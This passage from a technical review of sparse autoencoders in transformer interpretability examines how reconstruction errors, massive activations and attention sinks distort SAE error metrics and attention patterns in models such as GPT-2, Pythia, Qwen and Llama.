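The SAEs that gave the better predictions in the *ReSAE* splice mentioned earlier had an unusual training target. Much of the activation at one layer is information carried forward from earlier layers, so *ReSAE* fitted a linear map, plus a constant, between selected layers of Pythia-1.4B and trained each later SAE only on what the map did not predict. It then reconstructed each activation by adding the SAE's output to the map's prediction from the previous reconstruction.

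Ordinary SAEs explained 82.3–90.2% of the variance, depending on sparsity, while ReSAEs explained 78.0–86.4%. But when every SAE received the original activations, ReSAEs had the lower loss at every sparsity level. In this setting, a splice at all positions overwrites the effects of earlier splices, so the loss should depend only on the reconstruction at the last spliced layer. The variance figures summarise all four spliced layers, so comparing them with the loss is less direct than it looks.

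When each SAE received activations already altered by earlier splices, ordinary SAEs did better with very few active features, while ReSAEs did better with 160 and 320. The researchers suggest that a very sparse code can't represent enough of what the linear map leaves out. In Gemma-2-9B, ReSAEs with 160 active features also did better in this setting, raising the loss by 0.74 to 1.09 nats, compared with 1.59 to 2.37 for ordinary SAEs.

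The *ReSAE* paper interprets the Pythia result as a shift of capacity towards directions that the next layers use. That would fit the algebra, but neither this study nor the one by Engels and colleagues measured attention patterns.

The research log *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* reports a more extreme mismatch. An SAE with eight active features explained 96.1% of the variance in a middle layer of Pythia-410M, but splicing in its reconstructions raised the model's loss by about 76.5%. Part of the high score came from a few directions with very high variance. Delisle and Tan trace this effect to a single dominant direction in several models.

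The SAEs in the log were trained on only 10 million tokens, and its author warns that the comparisons between model sizes are uncertain. Further training of an SAE for the smaller Pythia-70M raised its explained variance only from 80.7% to 86.3% but halved the loss increase, from 66% to 33%.

### Damage that averages conceal

MSE is also an average over tokens, but a head's behaviour may matter at only a few of them. Suppose the squared error is 9 at one token in 200 and 2.25 at the rest. The error vectors at those rare tokens are twice as long as the others, but they raise the MSE by only 1.5%. If they fall on the names that a name-copying head must distinguish, the head may fail to copy the right name even though the MSE barely changes.

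Losing information can affect some tokens much more than others. Quemy measured how many dimensions of GPT-2's final-layer vector each prediction needed. Eight dimensions were enough for 34% of tokens, but 39% needed more than 128. Rare tokens usually needed the most. A formula based on average squared effects predicted that about 128 dimensions would bring the model within 15% of its original perplexity, but the model actually needed 384 to 512. Quemy attributes the gap to rare tokens, which have little effect on the average.

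Engels and colleagues found that larger SAEs mostly have trouble with the same tokens as smaller ones, so they do not spread the error more evenly. Multiplying a small SAE's error at each token by a constant predicts the larger SAE's error well. Engels and colleagues excluded the first 200 tokens of every text because earlier work had found early tokens easier to reconstruct. An MSE measured on short texts, such as the 64-token contexts Gao and colleagues used, may therefore understate the error on longer ones.

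Averages over heads can hide a head that attends to the wrong tokens, as they did in the pruned versions of GPT-2. Suppose a splice moves 0.01 of the attention in each of a layer's 12 heads at every position, except that in one head it moves 0.6 at one position in 100. The average over heads and positions is then 0.0105 instead of 0.0100, a difference a researcher would hardly notice, but that head could be attending to the wrong name every time a name matters.

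### Why "loss recovered" can look high

To check whether an SAE preserves what the model needs, researchers often report the loss recovered. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines it as

$$1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}} ,$$

where $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the model's loss with the reconstruction spliced in and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is its loss with the activation set to zero. An SAE that always returns zero scores 0%.

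Setting the residual stream to zero deletes everything the model has computed up to that layer. Gao and colleagues point out that this raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. Measured against this baseline, one SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss, even though inserting its reconstructions into GPT-4 raised the loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

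A rough calculation for GPT-2 small shows how little a single damaged head can change the loss-recovered score. Braun and colleagues measured an original loss of 3.139 nats, and one of their MSE-trained SAEs raised it by 0.145. If zeroing the residual stream reduced the model to guessing evenly among its 50,257 tokens, the loss would be about 10.8 nats, and the SAE would score about 98.1%. If a damaged head then raised the loss by 5 nats on one token in 500, making the correct token there about 150 times less likely, the average loss would rise by 0.01 nats and the score would fall by only 0.13 percentage points.

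In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs with about 80 to 1,930 active features per token all recovered 97.9% to 99.7% of the loss, although their scores on other tests differed widely. Some researchers calculate loss recovered using the mean activation as the baseline instead of zero. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that the two versions are not comparable, and that neither shows which part of the model's behaviour depends on the reconstruction error.

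A better baseline would not solve the problem entirely, because the loss depends only on the model's final predictions. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) notes that even a large change in the final vector barely affects predictions if it lies in directions to which the output matrix is nearly insensitive. Similarly, Farrell's GPT-2 induction head lost most of its attention to the right token even though the SAE recovered nearly all of the loss.

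Braun and colleagues found evidence that a model spliced with an end-to-end SAE may reach its predictions by a different path, perhaps with its heads attending to different tokens. They compared an MSE-trained SAE with one trained only to preserve the model's predictions. The two raised GPT-2's loss by almost the same amount (0.145 and 0.144 nats), but the second left much larger errors in the activations of every later layer. A third SAE, trained to preserve both the predictions and the later activations, raised the loss by 0.125 nats, and its errors in the later layers were close to those of the MSE-trained SAE.

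## What do very large activations and attention sinks do to the error figures?

In most language models, a few tokens have vectors so long that they account for nearly all the variance in the denominator of the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). An SAE that reconstructs those tokens well gets a good score even if it does much worse on the rest. Many heads also attend to these tokens by default, so the tokens affect attention as well as the error figures.

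### How massive activations arise

A massive activation is an extremely large value in a few dimensions of the residual stream at a few positions, usually including the first token. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the standard description. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) summarise the 2024 paper's finding that single entries can be a thousand to a million times as large as typical ones.

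Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the source of these very large activations in Llama and Qwen models. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP in the second of 32 layers creates them, and the MLP in the 31st cancels them by adding values of the opposite sign. The layers in between usually add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same dimensions, so the large activations stay in the residual stream for most of the network.

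The MLPs in these models multiply two linear readings of their normalised input $u$. In the affected dimensions, both readings respond to nearly the same direction $s$, so the output is approximately

$$\lambda\,(s\cdot u)^2$$

with a very large $\lambda$. Most tokens have almost no component along $s$. The first token nearly always has one, because the causal mask leaves it nothing to attend to but itself. Attention then applies the same linear map to it whatever the text, and that map turns it towards $s$. In all seven models that Sun and colleagues checked, more than 98% of vocabulary items produced massive activations when they came first, but few did so at later positions. Full stops and newlines can follow the same route, since early heads at those positions attend mostly to the token itself.

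*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that massive activations appear within one layer and keep a stable direction afterwards. Their exact trigger is less settled. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to a single number in the MLP's input, and reports that an earlier explanation from the same year fits only a few models.

### How a sink lets a head do little

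An attention sink is a position that receives much of a head's attention when the head has nothing specific to attend to. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues credit *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2024) with showing that heads in many models attend heavily to such positions, even though their tokens carry little meaning.

Normalisation connects massive activations to attention sinks. It scales down the vector of a token with massive activations to an ordinary length, which leaves the few huge entries at moderate size and shrinks the others almost to zero. Sun and colleagues found that different tokens with massive activations therefore give the heads nearly identical inputs, and that their keys vary in only one or two dimensions. A head can learn queries that match this nearly constant key, which gives it a default token to attend to in any text.

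Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the connection in Llama 3 8B by removing the first MLP's contribution to the first token. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token at least 30% of its attention on average. The removal cut the share of such heads from 85–100% to zero.

However, sinks do not require massive activations in every model. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and found that an extra normalisation step after each block reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, while their measure of sink frequency fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%. A model trained without massive activations apparently singles out the first token in another way. Llama 3 8B's sinks had come to depend on massive activations during training, so they disappeared when those activations were removed.

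A head's attention weights always sum to 1, but a sink lets the head output very little by putting most of that weight on the first token, whose value vector is usually close to zero. When Sun and colleagues gave each head a gate that could scale its output depending on the current activation, sinks nearly vanished (6.4%) and the model predicted text equally well. This supports the view that sinks serve to switch heads off.

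What would an SAE error do to such a head? Suppose the head gives 0.95 of its attention to the first token and 0.05 to all the others together, and an error lowers the first token's score by 1. These figures are illustrative. The other tokens' combined weight becomes

$$\frac{0.05}{0.95\,e^{-1} + 0.05} \approx 0.125 .$$

If the first token's value is zero, the output that this nearly inactive head adds to the residual stream keeps its direction but becomes 2.5 times as long. Yet total variation is only 0.075 and the KL divergence about 0.03 nats, so a researcher who looked only at those measures might dismiss the change.

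The change would be harmless if the other tokens' value vectors were short or nearly cancelled one another, because their combined output would be negligible even at 2.5 times the weight. The error would also be harmless if it lowered every other score by 1, since shifting every score in a row equally doesn't change the softmax. A wider score gap would reduce the effect. If the first token had 0.999 of the attention, the same error would raise the rest only from 0.001 to about 0.0027.

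### How much error the dominant direction hides

A single long vector can dominate the variance of a whole text. If the first token's vector is 100 times as long as each of the other 127, it contributes 10,000 units of squared length and the others contribute 127 together, so at least 98.7% of the total lies along one direction. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove the general bound, which also shows that this share rises if the other vectors point partly in the same direction as the first.

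Delisle and Tan worked out how this affects SAE scores. They trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B, and computed the first principal component (PC1) of each model's activations, the direction along which they vary most. PC1 accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance.

Let $w_1$ be PC1's share of the variance. The reported FVU is then a weighted average of the FVU along PC1 and the FVU in all other directions:

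$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}} .$$

The SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost exactly, so the first term nearly vanishes and

$$\frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}}{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1} .$$

For GPT-2, $w_1$ is 0.9685, so the reported figure understates the remaining error by a factor of about 32. The approximation was accurate to within 0.2% in all nine models for which Delisle and Tan tabulate it:

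| Model | Variance on PC1 | Reported FVU | FVU outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 0.0204 | 0.113 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 0.0103 | 0.149 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 0.0128 | 0.284 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.0467 | 0.208 |
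| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 |

Qwen-2.5-7B's SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance, the most of any model in the table, but they also missed the largest share of the variance outside PC1, at 33.0%.

The last column is probably closer to the error in the input that most heads receive. Layer normalisation scales every token's vector to a similar length, so an ordinary token's error matters relative to its own vector, not to the giant vector at the first position. When Delisle and Tan left out tokens with very large norms, the FVU of their GPT-2 SAEs rose from 0.004 to 0.094. The error's length rose from about 7% to about 31% of the activations' typical distance from their mean.

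PC1's share also changes with depth, as expected if massive activations appear in one layer and disappear in another. In Pythia-160M, it was 10% after the first layer, 93% after the fourth and 45% after the eleventh. FVUs from different layers of one model are therefore comparable only if the researcher removes PC1 first.

Delisle and Tan measured reconstruction, the model's loss and how consistently SAEs learn the same features, but not attention after a splice. The one attention measurement in their appendices uses original activations. For eight models, they tried to predict a token's attention to the first token in the next layer, averaged over heads. PC1 alone predicted at most 13% of the variation (measured by $R^2$), while the activation with PC1 removed predicted 74% to 94% in seven models and 21% in Qwen.

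The information about how strongly an ordinary token attends to the sink lies mostly outside PC1, where the reported FVU understates the error. This suggests that a splice is more likely to disturb a sink through the queries of ordinary tokens than through the sink's own key. This is only an inference, because a regression can pick up information that no head uses.

The size of the error at the sink itself supports the same conclusion for GPT-2. At tokens with norms above about 750, the mean squared error outside PC1 was 247, which corresponds to a length of about 16, or at most about 2% of the vector's length. In Qwen, the corresponding error was up to about 5%. Even a small error at the first token could matter, because every head compares every later query with that token's key.

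### Letting the dominant direction pass through unchanged

Delisle and Tan propose a fix they call bypass. They subtract the activation's component along PC1, train the SAE on what remains, and add the original component back to the reconstruction. The model therefore receives the original PC1 component plus whatever the SAE's output adds along that direction.

Across the nine models, bypass reduced the error outside PC1 by 0.8% to 33.9%, and it reduced the loss added by splicing in the SAE by 0.6% to 43.8%. Both reductions were largest in Qwen, where splicing in the standard SAE raised the loss by 0.115 nats and the bypass SAE raised it by 0.065. In GPT-2, the increase fell only from 0.081 to 0.074 nats. The loss figures come from one trained SAE of each kind per model, so the smaller differences deserve some caution.

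Bypass helps because it frees features that would otherwise be used for PC1. A TopK SAE can reconstruct PC1 from one well-aligned feature or from many partly aligned ones whose other components cancel, and its training objective doesn't favour either. Standard SAEs mostly did the second. At tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, about 63 of the 64 active features had a noticeable component along PC1, which left almost none to reconstruct the rest of the vector. In Qwen, bypass cut the squared error outside PC1 at large-norm tokens from about 21,000 to 2,500.

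Part of the gain could have come from the extra number that bypass carries for PC1. To check, Delisle and Tan reduced the SAE to 63 active features, so that both methods used 64 numbers per token. Qwen kept 99.4% of its improvement in reconstruction, and three other models kept 68% to 80%.

SAEs also divide up PC1 differently from one training run to the next. In five of the models, about 47 of the 50 features whose removal most damaged the predictions had no close counterpart in an SAE trained from a different random start. With bypass, most of the top 50 recurred. A head's response to removing one of these features may therefore depend on how that particular SAE divided up PC1.

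The model needs PC1, though its exact value may matter little. When Delisle and Tan replaced its coefficient with the overall average, GPT-2's loss rose from 3.93 to 4.73 nats and Qwen's from 2.58 to 8.44. When they instead used the average for each token position, GPT-2's loss was almost unchanged at 3.933, and Llama-3.1-8B's stayed at 2.600. Those two models seem to need a large value at the first position but not a precise one. Qwen's loss still rose to 4.44, perhaps because its massive activations also occur at positions that vary between texts.

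Whitening, another method, rescales the activations before they enter the SAE so that each principal component has a similar variance. On Qwen, it raised the total FVU to 2.4 times that of the standard SAE, but lowered the error outside PC1 by 39% and the spliced model's loss from 2.505 to 2.465. Someone choosing between the two SAEs by variance explained would therefore have picked the one with the higher loss. Bypass with the same number of coefficients matched the whitened SAE's loss without raising the total FVU.

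### How released SAEs treat the first token

SAEs that research groups have published differ greatly in how much error PC1 hides, largely because their developers prepared the activations differently. Delisle and Tan compared the error outside PC1 with the total in several collections:

| Released SAEs | Median ratio of FVU outside PC1 to total FVU |
|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Llama Scope, OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | 1.02–1.05 |
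| Pythia | 1.49 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 2.1 |
| Qwen Scope, all tokens | 98.8 |

For one of OpenAI's dictionaries, which Gao and colleagues trained on normalised activations, the ratio was 1.03 on those activations and 10.9 after converting them back to the original scale. Normalisation therefore makes the reported score more informative, but it does not necessarily improve the SAE. When Delisle and Tan trained their own Qwen SAEs on normalised activations, splicing them in gave a loss of 2.66, compared with 2.50 for the standard SAE.

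Qwen Scope's developers removed activations with extreme norms from the training data but did not give their cutoff. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm. At the early and middle layers, each cutoff removed about 0.8% of tokens and brought the ratio down to about 1.03. Their texts were 128 tokens long, so 0.8% is about one token per text, which would fit the removal of the first token in each.

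The few large-norm tokens can ruin a splice or make an SAE's score look better than it should. One Qwen Scope SAE at layer 7 had an FVU of 0.24 without them and 1.02 with them, which is worse than returning the mean activation every time. At layer 18, including these tokens improved another SAE's FVU from 0.33 to 0.23, even though its error outside PC1 became about 60 times larger. The FVU fell because the tokens added so much variance to the denominator.

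It is less clear how the other releases treat the first token. Delisle and Tan state that Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope exclude start, end and padding tokens, but this could mean that the developers excluded them when training the SAEs or that Delisle and Tan excluded them when evaluating the SAEs. Anyone who plans to splice in one of these SAEs at the first token should check the release's own documentation.

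The length of the test texts matters too, because the first token makes up a smaller share of a longer text. Delisle and Tan evaluated one released Pythia-160M SAE and found a total FVU of 0.024 on 128-token texts and 0.119 on 2,049-token texts, while the error outside PC1 stayed between 0.18 and 0.19. Total FVU was higher on the longer texts because the massive activations made up less of the variance, not because the SAE performed worse.

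For someone who splices at every position, the main danger is an SAE that never saw massive activations in training. Delisle and Tan trained such SAEs themselves by leaving out tokens with more than ten times the median norm, then spliced them in at all tokens:

| Model | Loss with standard SAE | Loss with SAE trained without large-norm tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.11 | 5.32 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.20 | 3.50 |
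| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.50 | 2.87 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.04 | 3.77 |

The GPT-2 SAE trained this way reconstructed slightly better than the standard one on tokens below the cutoff, so its higher loss probably comes from its failure at the large-norm tokens. Heads that rely on a sink would then compare their queries with a badly wrong key, and their attention could move to other tokens throughout the text. Nobody has measured whether this happens, but a researcher who found changed attention patterns after such a splice could easily blame the SAE's features for damage that came from one position.

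The simplest precaution is to leave the original activation in place at any token the SAE did not train on. Skipping only the first position may not be enough. Excluding the first position reduced PC1's share from 97% to 4% in GPT-2, but only from 95.7% to 91.6% in Pythia-1.4B, and in Qwen it stayed at 99.7%. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that some models have further sinks that behave differently from the one at the first token. Skipping tokens with large norms would catch massive activations at any position, but might miss some secondary sinks.

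The opening marker that many tokenisers add to a text also affects massive activations. In Gemma-2-2B, PC1 held 77% of the variance with the marker and 9% without it. In Llama-3.1-8B without the marker, PC1's share was above 90% even when Delisle and Tan excluded the first position, so massive activations had appeared at later tokens. A splice should therefore use the same opening marker as the SAE's training data, or the SAE may receive massive activations at positions where it never learned to reconstruct them.

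## Which reconstruction errors does a head ignore?

A badly reconstructed first token can disturb every head that uses it as a sink. At ordinary tokens, however, a head probably ignores most of an SAE's error. An error may do no harm for any of five reasons, each of which holds only under a condition:

| Why the error may not matter | Condition |
|---|---|
| It lies outside the directions the head reads | It must miss both the query directions and the key directions |
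| It shifts all of a query's scores equally | The shift must reach every key the query can see, including the first token |
| It changes scores far below the highest one | These scores must not rise enough to compete, singly or together |
| The head's output has little effect | The tokens that gain and lose attention must have similar values, or later layers must not use the difference |
| Other heads compensate | The error must spare the directions those heads read |

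### Errors in directions the head does not read

In GPT-2 small, a head's key matrix turns the 768 numbers of the normalised stream into 64, so at least 704 dimensions have no effect on the keys. An error that lies within those dimensions leaves every key unchanged, however large it is. If an error points in a random direction, about 8% of its squared length (64/768) falls in the dimensions that affect the keys. The queries may depend on 64 different dimensions, so at most a sixth of the squared length could change the pattern.

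An error that leaves one head's keys unchanged may still alter another's, because the key matrices of the 12 heads have 768 rows in total, enough to cover every direction in the stream. The 8% figure assumes random errors. If SAEs tend to leave out rare features that some heads depend on, a larger share of the error will fall in the directions those heads read.

Heads may not use all 64 dimensions equally. If a head's queries stay within a few dimensions, key errors in the other dimensions don't change its attention pattern. In a GPT-2-style head whose keys differ in only a few dimensions, query errors in the other dimensions don't change the pattern either.

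Several studies have found this kind of concentration, though to very different degrees. *Scaling Attention via Feature Sparsity* (2026) reports that 90% of the squared length of a head's queries or keys in Qwen3-0.6B typically lies in 50 to 60 of the 128 dimensions. *Efficient Low Rank Attention for Long-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the singular values of queries and keys also fall off quickly in Qwen2.5-7B and a long-context version of Llama 3 8B.

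The concentration is strongest in heads that attend a fixed distance back, such as to the previous token. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) found that the queries and keys of these heads lay almost along a single direction, although the residual-stream vectors and weight matrices that produced them had much higher rank. If every token has nearly the same query and key, the attention pattern must come mostly from the rotary embedding. Errors in representing a token's meaning should then barely affect the attention pattern, as long as they don't push the queries and keys off their common direction.

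Keys can occupy few dimensions without reflecting anything the model has learned about word order. In *All Routes Lead to Collapse* (2026), Pythia-160M's keys scored 0.885 on a measure of how well eight dimensions capture the distances between them, but keys with their token order shuffled reproduced 0.819 of that. A head's tolerance of query errors does not depend on why its keys occupy few dimensions.

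### The few directions behind a match

Even if a head's queries and keys spread over 50 dimensions, a particular match between two tokens may depend on only two or three. A singular value decomposition of the head's combined query-key matrix shows which ones. It splits the score into at most 64 terms:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\sum_{m=1}^{64} (u_i\cdot a_m)\,\sigma_m\,(b_m\cdot u_j) .$$

Here $a_m$ and $b_m$ are paired directions on the query side and the key side, and $\sigma_m$ is the strength of the pair. If the querying token has no component along $a_m$, a key error along $b_m$ cannot change the score.

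*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* applied this split to heads that help models complete a sentence with the right name. To cancel shifts shared by all keys, the researchers subtracted the average score of the other keys from the score of the attended key. They then counted the fewest terms needed to add up to that difference. In Pythia-160M, one to four terms were typically enough. Across 128 prompts in GPT-2, the count varied by head but was mostly small.

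The largest terms often came from pairs with the smallest $\sigma_m$, so one can't tell from the weights alone which errors are harmless. When the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, the contributions to the score in Pythia-160M were no longer concentrated in a few terms, so a few dominant singular values alone don't explain the small counts.

A head with a low count can still be sensitive to reconstruction errors. Suppose three terms contribute 3, 2 and −2. The total is 3, so the count is one, but an error that removed the −2 term would raise the score by 2. An error can also create a new term if the query has a strong component along some $a_m$ and the original key had none along $b_m$.

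The researchers' toy model suggests why heads might still ignore many features. They trained 20 features to share 10 dimensions, along with a head that had to respond only when one particular pair of features was present. After training, those two features were orthogonal to the other 18, so errors in the others would not affect the head. Real heads may have to respond to more features than they have dimensions, in which case some features must overlap.

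In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) looked for the directions behind known behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. In one task, the prompt listed nine objects in labelled boxes, and the model had to name the box that held one of them. The heads that found the right box used the object's place in the list, which usually occupied two or three dimensions, and its identity, which usually occupied nine or ten.

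To test these directions, the researchers swapped the corresponding parts of two boxes' keys. Swapping both parts moved most of the attention to the other box, while swapping random parts with the same number of dimensions had a negligible effect. But the random swaps probably changed the keys less, because the information about list order was among the directions in which the keys varied most. In a similar test with categories such as fruits and animals, swapping five dimensions moved only some of the attention, so those heads must also have used other directions.

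### Score changes that the softmax removes

Adding the same amount to every attention score in a row doesn't change the softmax output, which is why Liu and Deng measure a feature's role by simulated attention instead of raw scores. SAE errors are unlikely to be identical at every token, but the part they share still cancels. Suppose the errors in two scores each have a standard deviation of 1. The error in the difference between the scores then has a standard deviation of about 1.41 if the two errors are independent, but only about 0.45 if their correlation is 0.9.

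The cancellation can fail because of the first token. Its residual stream vector is unusual, and an SAE may reconstruct it very differently from the rest, so an error common to all the other tokens may be missing there. The head would then divide its attention among the other tokens in the same proportions as before, but the total they receive would change.

Errors that lower a score already far below the highest one also barely change the attention pattern, because the key's weight is already tiny. An SAE can therefore omit a feature that attracts attention to an already ignored token without doing any harm. Omitting a feature that keeps attention away from the token is riskier because it raises the score. Many small increases can also add up, as in the earlier example with 200 small keys.

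### Dictionaries trained to reproduce the pattern

If most variation in the residual stream doesn't affect a layer's attention, a dictionary that only has to preserve the attention pattern should need far fewer features. Researchers in the winter 2023–24 cohort of MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, tested this on layers 2, 6 and 10 (counting from zero) of GPT-2 small.

For each layer, they trained two dictionaries together. Both took the normalised residual stream as input, and one produced the queries for all 12 heads while the other produced the keys. They computed attention patterns from these queries and keys and trained the dictionaries to match the original patterns, using KL divergence as one of the losses.

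Two other losses kept training stable and prevented the dictionaries from rotating the queries and keys together. Such a rotation leaves every dot product unchanged, so the attention pattern would be right even though both the queries and the keys were wrong. The researchers later said that these losses did not seem very important and that better training might make them unnecessary.

Each dictionary had 2,400 entries, of which 14 to 20 were active at a typical token. Between 80% and 95% of the entries stopped being used during training, leaving roughly 120 to 480 in use. The researchers thought this might mean that attention depends on a surprisingly small number of features, but they also suspected that imperfect training was partly responsible.

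In a second stage, the researchers looked for the pairs of query and key features that mattered. Each combination of 2,400 query features, 2,400 key features and 12 heads has a number for how much it adds to an attention score, or about 69 million numbers per layer. The researchers trained an adjustable mask to remove as many of these numbers as possible while still matching the original attention patterns. It removed more than 99.9% of them, leaving 25,000 to 51,000 depending on the layer.

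In the researchers' published examples, the reconstructed patterns closely followed the originals, with small discrepancies where attention was more evenly spread. The reconstructions also avoided almost all of the increase in the model's loss caused by setting the whole pattern to zero. But that increase was relatively small, so this result is weak evidence that every head kept its pattern. The researchers did not report the error for each head separately.

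One query feature was active on a large share of tokens, and the texts that activated it most had no obvious theme. In the mask, one of its strongest partners was a key feature active only on the marker at the start of the text, and the pair affected several heads. The researchers suggested that the query feature makes heads attend to the first token, which lets them have little effect. A query error along this one direction out of 768 could therefore disturb several heads at many tokens.

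The dictionaries might have to be nearly seven times as large if they were trained on squared error instead. In reply to a reader's question, the researchers said they had tried this briefly early in the project and needed about 16,000 entries to get patterns of comparable quality, similar to the size of a residual-stream SAE for the same layer. They cautioned that they had not spent much time on these dictionaries and had probably not trained them well, so the ratio is only a rough indication.

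The comparison supports the view that heads ignore most SAE errors. If 2,400 entries are enough to reproduce the patterns, most of the variation in the stream must be irrelevant to that layer's attention, and errors confined to that variation would not change the patterns. But the comparison also shows why a low squared error doesn't guarantee accurate patterns. A dictionary trained on squared error uses much of its capacity to represent the irrelevant variation, so it has to be much larger before it also captures the variation that affects attention.

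A residual-stream SAE can't drop variation just because it has no effect on a layer's queries and keys, since the values, the MLPs and later layers use the same stream. It would have to preserve the directions that affect attention along with everything else, perhaps through an extra term in the training loss.

### Later decompositions

No later dictionary appears to use the attention pattern as its training target. The nearest successors decompose the model's weights or replace whole layers. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) rebuilt the query, key and value weights of GPT-2 small with an error, weighted by typical activations, below 4% in every layer. It compared the reconstructed attention pattern with the original in a separate test. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaced the attention and MLP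 layers of a two-layer model with sparse components and recovered an induction circuit.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They split the weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. They train the pieces so that as few as possible are needed for the model's output on any given text and the others can be switched off in any combination.

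In the second attention layer, only 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces remained in use, compared with 226 value pieces. The important part of the queries of all the heads in that layer therefore seems to have come from about 15 directions in the stream. When the researchers removed the query pieces one at a time, only one removal visibly changed average attention. That piece was important at 96.7% of tokens, and removing it sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly.

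The other 14 pieces may still matter. One of them responds to forms of "to be" and related verbs, as in "there is" or "it seems", so averaging over all tokens could hide its effect. An SAE error along that piece's direction could likewise matter whenever such a verb occurs but go unnoticed in the average.

Bushnaq and colleagues also tested how safely one can ignore pieces classed as unimportant for a given token. Weakening them at random across the whole model raised its loss only from 2.71 to 2.84. When the researchers instead used an optimiser to search for the most harmful combination, the KL divergence from the original predictions reached 0.83 after 20 steps and 25.3 after 160. Small effects that do little harm in random combinations can therefore do great damage when they all act in the same direction. SAE errors are neither random nor chosen to do harm, so their effect probably lies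 between these two results.

### Changes that later parts of the model absorb

An error that changes a head's pattern may still hardly affect the rest of the model. The positions that gain and lose attention may have similar value vectors, or another head may supply the same information, as GPT-2's backup name movers do. Other heads can't always compensate, though, because all the heads in a layer read the same residual stream, including its errors. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, several heads relied on one query direction to attend to recent tokens, so an error along that direction would weaken them all.

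Damage to two heads might also partly cancel in the model's predictions. The MATS researchers examined two heads in the eleventh layer of GPT-2 small, a name mover and a head that lowers the probability of words already in the text. The same pair of query and key features contributed most to both heads' attention to names. If an SAE lost the key feature, both heads might attend less to names, and their opposite effects on the prediction could partly offset each other. This is an inference that nobody has tested with a splice.

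Models trained from different random starts give indirect evidence that attention patterns can vary without much effect on a model's output. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compared such models on 100 prompts and found that their residual streams were consistently more alike than their attention heads. The paper suggests that this helps explain why the models produce similar outputs despite different patterns. However, each model's later layers were trained alongside its own heads, while an SAE splice changes the patterns of a finished model whose later layers have not been trained on the changed patterns.

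Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. In trained OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, they moved the last token's residual stream vector after the first layer step by step from its value in one prompt to its value in another, and measured how much the final layer's output changed.

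For two very different prompts, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then settled near the output for the second prompt. The researchers call the flat parts stable regions. For pairs of similar prompts, the output changed more evenly, which they interpret as movement within a single region. Randomly initialised models had no such regions, and the boundaries between regions grew sharper with training and model size. Results were similar in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

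A rough calculation suggests that many SAE errors are too short to cross a boundary. Delisle and Tan measured errors in GPT-2 that, excluding tokens with very large norms, were about 31% as long as the activations' typical distance from their mean. Two unrelated activations are typically $\sqrt{2}$ times that distance apart, so an error of this length would cover about 22% of the distance between them. Janiak and colleagues show jumps near the halfway point in their examples for the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B. However, this comparison uses different models, and an SAE's error may not point towards another real activation.

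An error's direction can matter more than its length. Lee and Heimersheim lengthened SAE errors at the seventh layer of GPT-2 small, where two real activations are about 82 units apart on average. With end-to-end SAEs, which are trained on the model's predictions, those predictions stayed close to the originals until the error was about 50 units long, then changed sharply. Errors from SAEs trained on squared error had a larger effect at shorter lengths. A model can therefore tolerate very long errors in some directions, and end-to-end training seems to move an SAE's errors into those directions.

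These experiments measured outputs, not attention patterns, so the MLP layers may have hidden changes in attention. Janiak and colleagues also changed only the last token, so all earlier keys were unchanged. In a full SAE splice, the last token's query is matched against keys that are all slightly wrong.

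## Can an attention pattern be explained from features if the error is left out?

Many reconstruction errors have little or no effect on a head's attention, so a researcher may hope to explain that attention from SAE features alone. An attention score is a sum of products, so the researcher can write down exactly which terms this explanation omits.

### Nine groups of terms

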